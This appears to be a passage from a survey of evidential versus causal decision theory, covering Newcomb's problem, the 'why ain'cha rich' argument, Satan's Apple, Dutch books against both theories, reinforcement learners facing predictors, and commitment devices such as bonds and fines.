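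EDT can help Eve too, if she thinks her choices about the apple are correlated. Suppose she treats each choice as a sure sign that she will make the same choice about every piece. Taking a piece is then worth −9 and refusing it is worth 0, so she stays in the Garden and eats nothing. If the correlation is weaker, so that taking a piece raises her probability of expulsion by only one percentage point, this lowers the expected utility of taking it by 0.1. She takes the first three pieces, which are worth 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and refuses the fourth, worth 1/16. But if she becomes sure that she will refuse all the later pieces whatever she does about the fourth, taking it is no longer evidence that she will be expelled, and she wants it again.

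### If you're so smart

The best-known argument for EDT is that its followers end up richer than CDT's in Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper, who defended CDT, imagined the other side asking them, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $900,000 and people who take both average $101,000. Causal decision theorists accept these figures.

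Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, considers how to state the argument fairly. One version has the premise that the rational choice is the one with the highest average return. The average return for people who choose an act is its evidential expected utility, so this premise assumes that EDT is right. Wells prefers to treat the argument as an inference to the best explanation: followers of EDT are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally.

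Gibbard and Harper offered a different explanation, that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. A follower of EDT will answer that an act can't be irrational if people who choose it reliably get a million dollars.

Wells supports the causal explanation with a story about eye colour. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes, and nothing otherwise. Blue-eyed people happen to take one box, and green-eyed people take both. The blue-eyed people get rich, but each leaves $1,000 behind for no reason. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might similarly scan people's brains for a property that one-boxers tend to have. One-boxers would then be rich because they tend to have the property, and two-boxers would have had no million to win.

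A follower of EDT takes both boxes in the eye-colour case, because she already knows the colour of her eyes and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is her best evidence about the scan's result. She can therefore accept Wells's verdict on the blue-eyed people and deny that it applies to Newcomb's problem. Still, the story shows that the richer group need not be the more rational one.

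Schwarz makes the same point with a dinner for decision theorists. The host offers known supporters of CDT a five-star menu, and known supporters of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT. Schwarz holds that comparing how well people do is relevant only if they all face the same choice.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this reply the opportunity defence and argues that many philosophers can't consistently use it. In a Frankfurt case, someone stands ready to make an agent act in a certain way, but never has to intervene because the agent does it anyway. Advocates of these cases typically say that the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees must give up the opportunity defence. A causal theorist who rejects that description can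 still use it.

The defence works less well for the seller's boxes. She tends to fill both boxes for a follower of EDT, whom she expects to buy neither, and only one for a follower of CDT, so their opportunities differ. But when she correctly expects a follower of CDT to buy box 2, she puts $3 in box 1. He could have made $2 by choosing that box, or kept his dollar by choosing neither. A lack of opportunities therefore doesn't explain his loss.

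Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that ending up with less than someone else proves little. For any decision theory, one can invent a problem that rewards people just for following a rival theory. But this method doesn't produce cases in which people hand over money they could have kept. They argue that such cases also matter more in practice, because a seller has a reason to set them up, whereas someone who never expects to meet Newcomb's predictor might not care what CDT implies about that problem.

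### Where followers of EDT end up poorer

Gibbard and Harper answered the challenge with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT takes both once she has seen the contents, since her choice can tell her nothing more about them. The predictor foresees this and leaves her with $1,000. Someone who would take only the one box whatever she saw would usually find the million in it. (Gibbard and Harper have to exclude people whose habits would make a correct prediction impossible, such as someone who takes one box only when it is empty.)

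A follower of EDT would therefore rather not look. In a variant that Wells describes, the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, a follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes and average $101,000. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and average $900,000 before the fee, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. This violates I. J. Good's principle that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so costs almost nothing. But if the fee is less than $799,000, she still ends up richer on average than a follower of CDT, who looks and takes both boxes.

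Arntzenius looked for a case in which followers of CDT get richer. In his example, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. The agent must bet on one team in every game. Before she bets, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

| | Yankees win the game | Red Sox win the game |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
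| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

According to Arntzenius, a follower of CDT ignores the announcement, since it has no causal bearing on the game. She bets on the Yankees every time and averages:

0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game

A follower of EDT compares what each bet would bring given what the predictor has told her.

| | Told that she will win | Told that she will lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
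| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

Betting on the Red Sox is better in both columns, so she does it in every game and averages:

0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $2 = −$0.70 per game

After ten games, the follower of CDT is about $7 up and the follower of EDT about $7 down.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages the winnings over the wrong set of acts. Wells, who has no sympathy for EDT, also thinks the case fails. Before the predictor speaks, everyone expects Yankees bets to do better, but EDT doesn't yet recommend the Red Sox. Once the predictor has spoken, EDT recommends the Red Sox, and Red Sox bets then do better. Among people told that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox make $2 and the others make $1. Among people told that they will lose, those who bet on the Red Sox lose only $1. Followers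 of CDT come out ahead overall because most of them are told that they will win, so a defender of EDT can offer an opportunity defence of her own.

The $7 gain for CDT is doubtful too. Suppose that a follower of CDT hears that she will lose, and let y be her probability that the Yankees will win. Betting on the Yankees is worth 3y − 2 dollars and betting on the Red Sox is worth 2 − 3y, so she prefers the Yankees only if y is above 2/3. But if she is going to lose, the Yankees win only if she bets on the Red Sox. She therefore prefers to bet on the Yankees only if she thinks it less than one-third likely that she will. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she would rather bet on the Red Sox, and if she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she would rather bet on the Yankees, much like the man in Damascus. Arntzenius's calculation assumes an agent with no opinion about which bet she will make. Wells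 shows that an agent who has such an opinion would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, whether she followed CDT or EDT.

Conitzer (2015) gives a Dutch book against EDT in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first awakening before the second. Halfers think her probability for heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and thirders think it should be 1/3.

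A simple pair of bets is enough to catch a thirder. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that pays her $2.50 on heads and costs her $2.40 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that pays her $1 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. If she follows EDT, she treats taking the bet now as a sign that she takes it at every awakening, so she counts the win on tails twice:

2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33

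She accepts. If the coin landed heads, she has won $2.50 and lost $3, for a net loss of 50 cents. If it landed tails, she has lost $2.40 and won $1 twice, for a net loss of 40 cents. On Sunday she values the waking bets at −$0.50, so she would bind herself then to refuse them if she could.

A halfer would turn down this waking bet, but Conitzer's construction works against halfers as well as thirders. It depends on Beauty treating her choice as evidence of what she chooses in other awakenings where her information is symmetric. A follower of EDT who denied that correlation would not be exploited by it.

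### Who gains from the Binding Principle

Meacham points out that the Binding Principle, under which bad results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves, helps EDT more than CDT. With transparent boxes, a follower of EDT who can bind herself will commit to taking one box before she sees what the boxes contain, and will find the million. In the betting series, she will commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor speaks, and will end up $7 ahead. Under the principle, then, the losses she suffers in both cases when she can't bind herself don't count against EDT.

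Binding can't help a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem if the prediction is made before he is born, while a follower of EDT takes one box without needing to bind herself. If the Binding Principle is true, the question of why causal theorists aren't rich still counts against CDT, and the usual ways of turning it against EDT fail.

One might try to construct a matching case for EDT in which an agent who follows it knows the contents of both boxes from the start of her life. She would have no earlier chance to bind herself, and would take both boxes. Meacham replies that she would never have expected to get rich by taking one box. He thinks the challenge is troubling only for someone who can see beforehand that another choice would generally leave her richer and then doesn't make that choice.

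Arntzenius and colleagues proposed the excuse to defend ordinary causal decision theory, but Arntzenius can't use it for Eve and also hold the betting series against EDT. Someone who rejects the principle, as Meacham does, can count the transparent boxes against EDT and the opaque ones against CDT, so comparing riches favours neither theory.

### A fair coin and a light

Wells tries to give followers of both theories the same opportunities. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a box contains a check for $6,000 if a fair coin landed heads and a bill for $4,000 if it landed tails. The agent must accept the box, either for free or for $3,000. Paying is pointless, since the contents are the same either way.

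After the toss, a predictor foresaw whether the agent would pay for the box, and set a light.

| | Foresaw that she would pay | Foresaw that she would take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | second coin toss sets the light | light on |
| Bill in the box | light off | second coin toss sets the light |

The agent can look at the light before deciding about the box. If she would rather decide without looking, she must pay $2,000.

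Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is infallible, and that a follower of EDT sees the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor foresaw it, and in that column the light is on only when there is a check, so she is certain to make $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the chance of a check is only 2/3. The table gives the evidential expected utility of each choice, to the nearest dollar.

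| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 |

She therefore pays for the box whether the light is on or off. Before she looks, however, her choice gives her no evidence about the contents, and she thinks a check and a bill are equally likely whatever she chooses. She expects to lose $2,000 if she looks and then pays for the box. So she pays $2,000 not to look, because she will then take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, counting the fee. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and makes $1,000 on average.

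In both groups, half the people get a box with a check in it. Wells concludes that the followers of EDT are poorer because they choose badly. He also rejects the excuse that they lacked the ability to bind themselves, since the followers of CDT lacked it too and did better. A feature that both groups share can't explain the difference between them. (The same reasoning counts against CDT in the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, where a follower of EDT keeps his 20 cents without any binding.)

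Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT despite having the same opportunities. He identifies four decision problems that Wells's example could describe and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also offers another case in which the opportunities are equal and followers of CDT do worse.

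Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains Ahmed's complaint as one about the first stage. When deciding whether to look, a follower of EDT knows that she will use EDT afterwards, and a follower of CDT knows that she will use CDT. They have different evidence about something that affects the value of looking, so they aren't making the same decision.

Wells's own remarks on binding partly support this complaint. He says that a follower of EDT does not have the option of looking and then taking the box for free, because she doubts that she would carry it out. A follower of CDT has no such doubt. By this standard, the two have different options at the first stage, even though the coin toss works the same way for both. But the standard would also protect CDT in the opt-out case, because a buyer who knows that he will want a box on Tuesday does not have the option of declining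 both of the seller's offers.

Weatherson sides with Wells for a different reason. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT expects the opaque box to be empty, while a follower of EDT expects it to be full. If a comparison is unfair when people expect different things of themselves, then the comparison in the original argument for EDT was also unfair.

He also constructs a case that avoids the complaint. An agent sees how a fair coin landed and says "up" or "down". A predictor, who can't see the coin but has foreseen her strategy, hears what she says and guesses how the coin landed. The table gives her winnings.

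| | He guesses right | He guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, she says "down" | 44 | 0 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. Suppose the coin has landed tails. If the predictor expected her to say "up" either way, he learns nothing from hearing it and guesses at random. He also guesses at random if she surprises him by saying "down". Saying "up" is then worth 34 on average, and saying "down" is worth 22. If he expected her to say "down" after tails, saying "up" misleads him and brings her 40, while saying "down" brings her 44.

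A follower of EDT compares the 34 she would get if he foresaw "up" with the 44 she would get if he foresaw "down". She says "down". The predictor can then always tell how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of the causal theory that Gallow defends adds up each row instead. "Up" has 34 + 40 and "down" has 22 + 44, so she says "up" after tails too. The predictor has to guess, and her average is:

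(400 + 40 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

Other causal theories give different advice here, and at least two agree with EDT. Weatherson isn't arguing for Gallow's theory. If the prize for a wrong guess after heads were any positive amount below 60, instead of 400, the follower of EDT would end up with more money, although both agents would choose exactly as before. So this prize determines which agent is richer, even though it has no bearing on what either should say after tails, which is the only point where they disagree.

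Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise argues that the wealth of EDT's followers in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate the theory, because their success doesn't generalise. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a causal theorist concludes that we should look at how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have. A two-boxer adds $1,000 to what he would otherwise have received, however little that is. But this measure is no more neutral than average winnings, since it counts only what people's choices cause.

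Average winnings can't settle the dispute over a single choice made without new information, because a follower of EDT always picks the act whose performers do best on average. She loses only when she learns something first or has to choose more than once. In those cases, comparing average winnings can reveal a conflict between an agent's earlier preferences and later choices, but both theories produce such conflicts. The follower of EDT pays $2,000 to avoid seeing a light, and the follower of causal decision theory pays 20 cents to avoid being sold a box. In her defense, she would learn something before changing her mind and he would not, but she knows that she would make the same purchase whichever way the light was set.

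## What changes when the same deal is offered many times

A buyer who accepts the Adversarial Offer once loses 25 cents on average but has a one-in-four chance of gaining $2. If he keeps accepting, he will almost certainly end up losing money overall.

Eve also loses through repeated choices in Satan's Apple, but there the penalty depends on the whole series of choices. When the seller repeats her offer, the gains and losses from each round add up. The buyer can expect a loss in the first round and a larger total loss with each further round he plays.

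Suppose she makes the offer 1,000 times, refilling the boxes each time, and has an independent 75 per cent chance of being right in each round. The table shows how a buyer who always takes a box will do.

| Purchases | Average result | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.25 | 25% |
| 10 | −$2.50 | 22% |
| 100 | −$25 | 3% |
| 1,000 | −$250 | under 1 in 100 million |

If she also lets him cancel each sale for 20 cents, and he always does, he is certain to lose $200. He would lose nothing if he refused both offers every time.

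A causal decision theorist can dispute how the observer values a single purchase, but after 1,000 purchases he is almost certainly poorer. He can foresee this, so before the first round he would pay almost $250 to avoid the whole series. But once the series begins, he still finds a box that looks worth buying in every round.

### Two records of the same thousand rounds

One might expect experience to cure him. Suppose the seller opens both boxes after each sale, and he writes down what was in them. He always buys, and she never expects him to decline, so exactly one box is full each time. If he buys each box 500 times, his notes will look roughly like this:

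| | Rounds | Box 1 full | Box 2 full |
|---|---|---|---|
| He bought box 1 | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| He bought box 2 | 500 | 375 | 125 |
| All rounds | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

His record of purchases shows that the box he bought was full in only 250 (125 + 125) of the 1,000 rounds. The bottom row, which records only the contents, seems to favour buying, since each box was full half the time and was therefore worth 50 cents more than its price. An uneven split would only make one of the boxes look better.

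A follower of CDT who estimates the chance that each box is full without considering his own choice will use the bottom row. He can accept the record of purchases, but it only confirms what he knew from the start, that the seller is right three times in four, so more experience gives him no reason to stop buying.

Learning methods that minimise regret also use the record of contents. Regret is what the best single option would have earned minus what the learner earned in the same rounds. Always buying box 1 would have made $500 if the contents had stayed the same, and the buyer lost $250, so his regret is $750.

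Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that an agent can sometimes reduce its regret only by earning less. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because the second option would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second option earns only 1/4 but has no regret, because the first would have paid no more.

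Other learners try each act, record the reward it brought, and repeat what has worked. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, points out that this amounts to following EDT, and calls the result trivial to prove. The average reward from past purchases of box 1 estimates the reward the agent can expect given that it buys box 1, which is the quantity EDT uses.

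The two records differ even more for the $60 swap. Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent swaps every time. Whenever someone opens the boxes, the one he gave up contains the bill for $100 and the one he received is empty, so each swap seems to have saved him $40. But his record of payments shows a loss of $60 every time. If he ever kept his box, he would find that he lost nothing.

### Predicting the act or knowing only the odds

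Whether an agent that learns from its rewards will stop buying depends on what the seller can predict. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, distinguish a predictor that can predict the agent's act from one that knows only the agent's policy, meaning the probability that it chooses each act.

If the seller predicts the act and is right three times in four, buying either box loses $0.25 on average, while declining yields $0. Because these averages are fixed, this is an ordinary learning problem. An early win may keep the learner buying for a while, but if it continues to try every act, it will eventually learn that declining is best. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports early experiments with basic learners in versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In both, the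 learners came to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which the paper contrasts with the causal approach.

Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for computer programs, which can choose pseudo-randomly even when someone who has read their code knows the odds. In their example of self-driving cars, a car may do better on any given day by driving carefully, but human drivers who know that such cars are always careful may cut in front of them more often.

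Suppose the seller knows the buyer's odds and makes her prediction by a separate random draw with the same odds. If he buys box 1 with probability a, it contains money with probability 1 − a, so buying it is worth:

3 × (1 − a) − 1 = 2 − 3a dollars

The value of each act now depends on how often he takes it.

| Policy | Box 1 is worth | Box 2 is worth | Declining is worth | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
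| Always buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | $0 | −$1 |
| Always decline | +$2 | +$2 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy each box half the time | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | $0 | +$0.50 |
| Do each of the three a third of the time | +$1 | +$1 | $0 | +$0.67 |

The last policy earns the most, but a learner that estimates the value of each act won't stay with it. The learner will estimate that buying is worth a dollar more than declining, so it will decline less often. Only the third policy is ratifiable, meaning that every act it uses is best for an agent following that policy.

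Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally for learners whose estimates become accurate and that come to choose the act they rate highest. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one under any fixed policy. The learner can therefore settle only on taking both, which earns it 5, although always taking one box would earn it 10.

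They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards vary continuously with the policy, but some learners can't reach it. One common kind usually takes the act with the best average reward so far and tries another at random, less and less often. It can't settle on buying each box half the time, because it always favours one act. Against this seller it will mostly decline. When it does try a box, the box is almost certainly full and the learner gains $2. It then keeps buying that box until two or three losses cancel the gain. These bursts become rarer as it experiments less, so in the long run it roughly breaks even.

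In other problems, the learner may never settle into a pattern. Bell and colleagues simulated learners playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each move as often as the learner does, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. The learners kept switching favourite moves, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the learners would never settle, but haven't proved it.

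An agent that evaluates whole policies can avoid these problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, tests an agent that picks the policy with the best worst case. In a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55 per cent, as the best policy does. But it already knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so it learns nothing from repeated play in this test.

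### A buyer who tests promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer set a standard that a learner must meet over an endless sequence of decisions. The learner sees only the reward from the option it takes, and their theory assigns no reward to the options it doesn't take.

One example is a simplified Adversarial Offer. A safe option always pays 1/2. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore gets nothing whenever it takes the risky option. But if it knew it would take the safe option, the risky one would look better, so an agent cannot both always know what it will do and always choose the option that looks better.

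In each round, the learner chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The standard has two parts:

- In the long run, the learner's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must keep testing it, and the total by which its rewards fall short of its promises must grow without limit.

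One hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2. Its promise always holds, so the learner can't keep rejecting it forever. From some point on, the learner's estimates must be at least 1/2. In the long run, those estimates can't exceed the actual rewards on average, so the learner's average reward must also approach at least 1/2. Since the risky option never yields a reward when taken, the learner must choose the safe one in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

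The same reasoning applies whenever an option guarantees a known reward. In the original Adversarial Offer, declining guarantees $0, so a learner that meets the standard can't keep losing 25 cents a round or keep paying 20 cents to cancel.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such a learner by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its funds. The learner follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises a profit from box 2 will soon run out of money. The learner also gives each hypothesis a small allowance, so one that has run out can eventually bid again. The learner may therefore keep buying boxes forever, though less and less often.

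The guarantee applies only in the limit. A learner could lose $250 in the first 1,000 rounds, or in the first 1,000 after a million, and still meet the standard. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the learner comes to take one box in Newcomb's problem, contrary to CDT. This buyer learns to avoid the losses because he no longer follows CDT.

### When refusing today pays off later

None of these learners refuses a box in one round to influence a later one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of their learners can come to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each tries to do well only in the current round. They therefore distinguish this from the familiar result that players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game by rewarding and punishing each other.

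A follower of CDT who cares about his total winnings does have a reason to refuse if it would change later offers or his own later choices. Let v be the amount he expects to gain from today's purchase, by causal standards, and let k be the average number of later purchases that refusing today would prevent. He expects each later purchase to lose him 25 cents, so:

Value of buying today − value of refusing today = v − 0.25k dollars

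If v is 50 cents, he should refuse when refusing would prevent more than two later purchases. This might happen if buying is habit-forming. But under the no-influence assumption, and with a seller who will make the same offers whatever the buyer does, k is zero, so he buys in every round, however many are left.

Refusing could also protect his reputation. Suppose that as long as he has never bought a box, the seller expects him to decline and fills both boxes. After his first purchase, she expects him to buy every time, and again correctly predicts which box he will choose three times in four. Buying today would bring him $2 for certain, but he knows that he would then buy in every later round, losing an average of 25 cents each time. If he expects more than eight later rounds, he should decline.

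For example, suppose that after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another. He can then always expect nine more rounds on average, so buying today is worth $2 − 9 × $0.25 = −$0.25. He declines every time for ordinary causal reasons, and the seller is right to expect him to.

This reason can disappear if both of them know which round will be the last. In round 1,000, he has no future offers to protect, so he will buy a box. If the seller knows that he follows CDT, she will foresee this and fill the boxes accordingly, even if he has declined 999 times. Declining in round 999 therefore won't help him in round 1,000, so he will buy in round 999 too, and she will foresee that as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so he buys every time and loses $250 on average.

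Reinhard Selten made this kind of argument famous in "The Chain Store Paradox" (1978). A chain has shops in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If a rival does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain will share the market, and the last rival knows this. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Selten accepted this logic, but as practical advice he found it more convincing to fight early price wars, which might deter later rivals.

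The argument works only if the seller reasons about what the buyer will do at the end. If she looked only at his past choices, he could decline 999 times and then collect $2 in the last round.

Even when he knows which round is last, he can still have a reason to refuse if one refusal ends the offers for good. Suppose he always expects to gain 60 cents from the current box. He buys in any of the last three rounds, because the later purchases would cost him at most 50 cents on average. With four rounds left, buying would lead to three more purchases and an average loss of 75 cents, so he refuses. With five left, he buys because he knows he will refuse next time. The pattern repeats every four rounds. If the seller plans 1,000 offers, he refuses the first and loses nothing, but if she plans 1,001, he buys once and then refuses.

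### How predictable people are

Repetition also gives the seller more chances to study the buyer. Wolfram's *how to win at rock paper scissors* (2014), a company blog post, explains that nobody can beat a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability. But people are bad at choosing randomly, so a program can beat them over a long run of games.

The online program that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention is their best evidence for how large this advantage might be. It succeeds about 62 per cent of the time, excluding ties. A seller making the original offer, with a $3 prize, has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to make a profit, so at 62 per cent she would lose about 15 cents per sale. If she lowered the prize to $2.30, she would make about 12 cents per sale, or $120 over 1,000 rounds. The buyer would still value one of the boxes at least 15 cents above its price.

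The comparison is loose, however. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, and if a third of the rounds were ties, the program won about 41 per cent of all rounds, compared with the 33 per cent it would win by chance. The website reported its own results, which didn't come from a controlled experiment. Its visitors had no money at stake, so they may not have been trying hard. An average over 2.2 million rounds doesn't show how predictable any one person is, or whether people become harder to predict after losing for a while.

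The program also learns from its opponent's earlier moves and from other people's play. A seller meeting a buyer for the first time would have no record of his earlier moves, so these results are better evidence that she could exploit him over many rounds than that she could do so in one.

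## What external commitment devices can replace

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can stop losing money without learning from experience or giving up CDT if something outside him changes what he stands to gain on Tuesday. A commitment device does this by removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. On Tuesday he still applies the causal formula, but the act he planned then has the highest causal expected utility. Under a rule that imitates binding, he would perform the planned act even when its causal expected utility was lower than that of another option.

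### A ride out of the desert

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose car breaks down in a desert. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and promises her a large reward if she drives him home. He can't pay until they arrive, he can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. She can tell, so she refuses to drive him and he spends the night in the desert.

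Deciding to keep his promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that the man can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. He could make that decision only if he already believed that he would sometimes act against his own interests.

Decision theorists have turned the driver into a predictor. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the ride is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, and the driver takes him only if she predicts that he will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and give it to her. A follower of CDT wouldn't pay, because paying can't affect a ride he has already had. A follower of EDT wouldn't pay either, because he already knows that he is safe. The driver predicts that neither will pay, so she leaves them both in the desert.

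Suppose the traveller can sign an enforceable bond before the driver decides whether to take him to the city. Under the bond, he forfeits $1,500 if he gets there and doesn't pay her.

| In the city | Without the bond | With the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the driver | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Keep the money | $0 | −$1,500 |

With the bond, under CDT he should pay, because paying saves him $500. The driver foresees that he will pay and takes him to the city, so he ends up $999,000 better off than if he had stayed in the desert. He never forfeits the $1,500, so a larger bond would cost him no more. The forfeit only has to exceed $1,000, or $2,000 if he thinks there is only a 50% chance that a court would enforce it. The driver also has to know about the bond, because it gets him the ride only by changing her prediction.

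She doesn't have to be a good judge of character for the bond to be worth signing. Suppose that she always takes people who will pay, and let s be the chance that she mistakenly takes someone who won't. The traveller should sign if:

$999,000 > s × $1,000,000

This holds whenever s is below 0.999, so he should sign if she would leave behind more than one non-payer in a thousand.

*Functional Decision Theory* treats paying the driver as equivalent to taking one box in Newcomb's problem when both boxes are transparent. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that followers of CDT and EDT could both raise their expected winnings in that problem to $990,010 by binding themselves in advance to take one box if they see the million. Binding themselves to take one box whatever they see would give an expected $10 less, because they would have to leave the other $1,000 behind even if the predictor mistakenly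 left out the million, which has a one per cent chance of happening.

Another kind of device changes the agent rather than his options. In a case that Parfit calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit thinks taking the drug is rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. He uses the case to reject the claim that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational.

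A causal decision theorist could say the same about a pill that made the traveller keep his promises. It would be rational to take the pill in the desert but still irrational to pay in the city. The bond avoids this difficulty because a traveller who has signed it follows CDT both when he signs and when he pays.

### The box offer by date

In the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, on Sunday the seller predicts which choice the buyer will make, on Monday he offers to cancel the sale for $0.20, and on Tuesday he offers the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer would avoid the certain loss if he could commit on Monday to a course of action. They don't compare commitments made on different days, so the table below is a new calculation from their numbers. It assumes that the commitment device is free, that the buyer always follows CDT, and that the seller is right 75 per cent of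 the time whether or not the buyer is committed.

| When he can bind himself | Available commitments | What he does | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | any plan | binds himself to buy neither box | $0 |
| Monday | any plan | binds himself to buy a box | −$0.25 |
| Monday | only "buy neither" | binds himself to buy neither box | $0 |
| Tuesday | only "buy neither" | pays on Monday to cancel the sale | −$0.20 |

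On Saturday, his commitment can still influence the seller, so he rejects any plan that includes buying a box. By Monday, she has filled the boxes, and committing to buy one looks worth at least 50 cents to him, just as buying one would on Tuesday.

The buyer does better if he has a device on Monday that lets him commit only to buying neither box. If the device were available only on Tuesday, it would be useless, because a box would look worth buying by then and he would refuse to commit. He can foresee this on Monday, so in that case he pays the 20 cents.

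The unrestricted device could even make him easier to exploit. On Monday he expects to gain at least 50 cents with it and lose 20 cents without it, so he would pay almost 70 cents for it. The device's seller could therefore take more from him than the seller of the boxes does. He would then bind himself to buy a box and lose another 25 cents on average, bringing his total loss to nearly 95 cents.

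A fine can replace the restricted device. The buyer gains at most $2 from a box, when it contains the $3, so if he owes a fine of more than $2 for any purchase, declining is better whatever he believes about the boxes. He has reason to accept this arrangement on Monday, and he never pays the fine because he then buys nothing.

A smaller fine may fail because expecting to decline makes the boxes look more valuable. If he is sure he will decline, he thinks the seller has probably filled both boxes, and he values each at about $1.63 after the price, so he would still want to buy if the fine were $1.50. A fine that is too small could also make his loss much larger. Suppose he values box 2 at $1.10 after the price, as in the earlier example, and faces a $1 fine with no chance to cancel the sale. The box still looks worth 10 cents after the fine, so he buys it, pays the fine, and loses $1.25 on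 average, five times his average loss without the fine.

The seller's 20-cent cancellation is itself a commitment device, since it removes Tuesday's options. The seller is charging the buyer for protection from a danger she created. A competitor could offer to bind him to the same result for one cent, and he would accept. He would then lose a cent for certain, whereas someone who could rely on himself to refuse the boxes would lose nothing. Competition among sellers of such devices can make the sure loss from the Dutch book very small, but only a free device would eliminate it.

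### Fines on Eve's apple

Eve is free to take each piece of Satan's apple, and each one makes her better off whatever she does about the rest. Suppose that somebody fines her for every piece after the twentieth, and sets each fine at twice what the piece is worth to her. The effect of taking piece n, compared with refusing it, is now:

2^(−n) − 2 × 2^(−n) = −2^(−n)

This is negative whether she takes finitely or infinitely many of the other pieces. Refusing therefore dominates taking for every piece after the twentieth. She takes the first twenty, stays in the Garden, and gets more than 0.999999 of the apple.

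The fines can be small because each one only has to outweigh a single piece. If she took every late piece, her fines would add up to less than 0.000002, on the scale where expulsion is a loss of 10. But the fines have to cover almost all the pieces. If they applied only to even-numbered pieces, she would take all the odd-numbered ones and lose the Garden.

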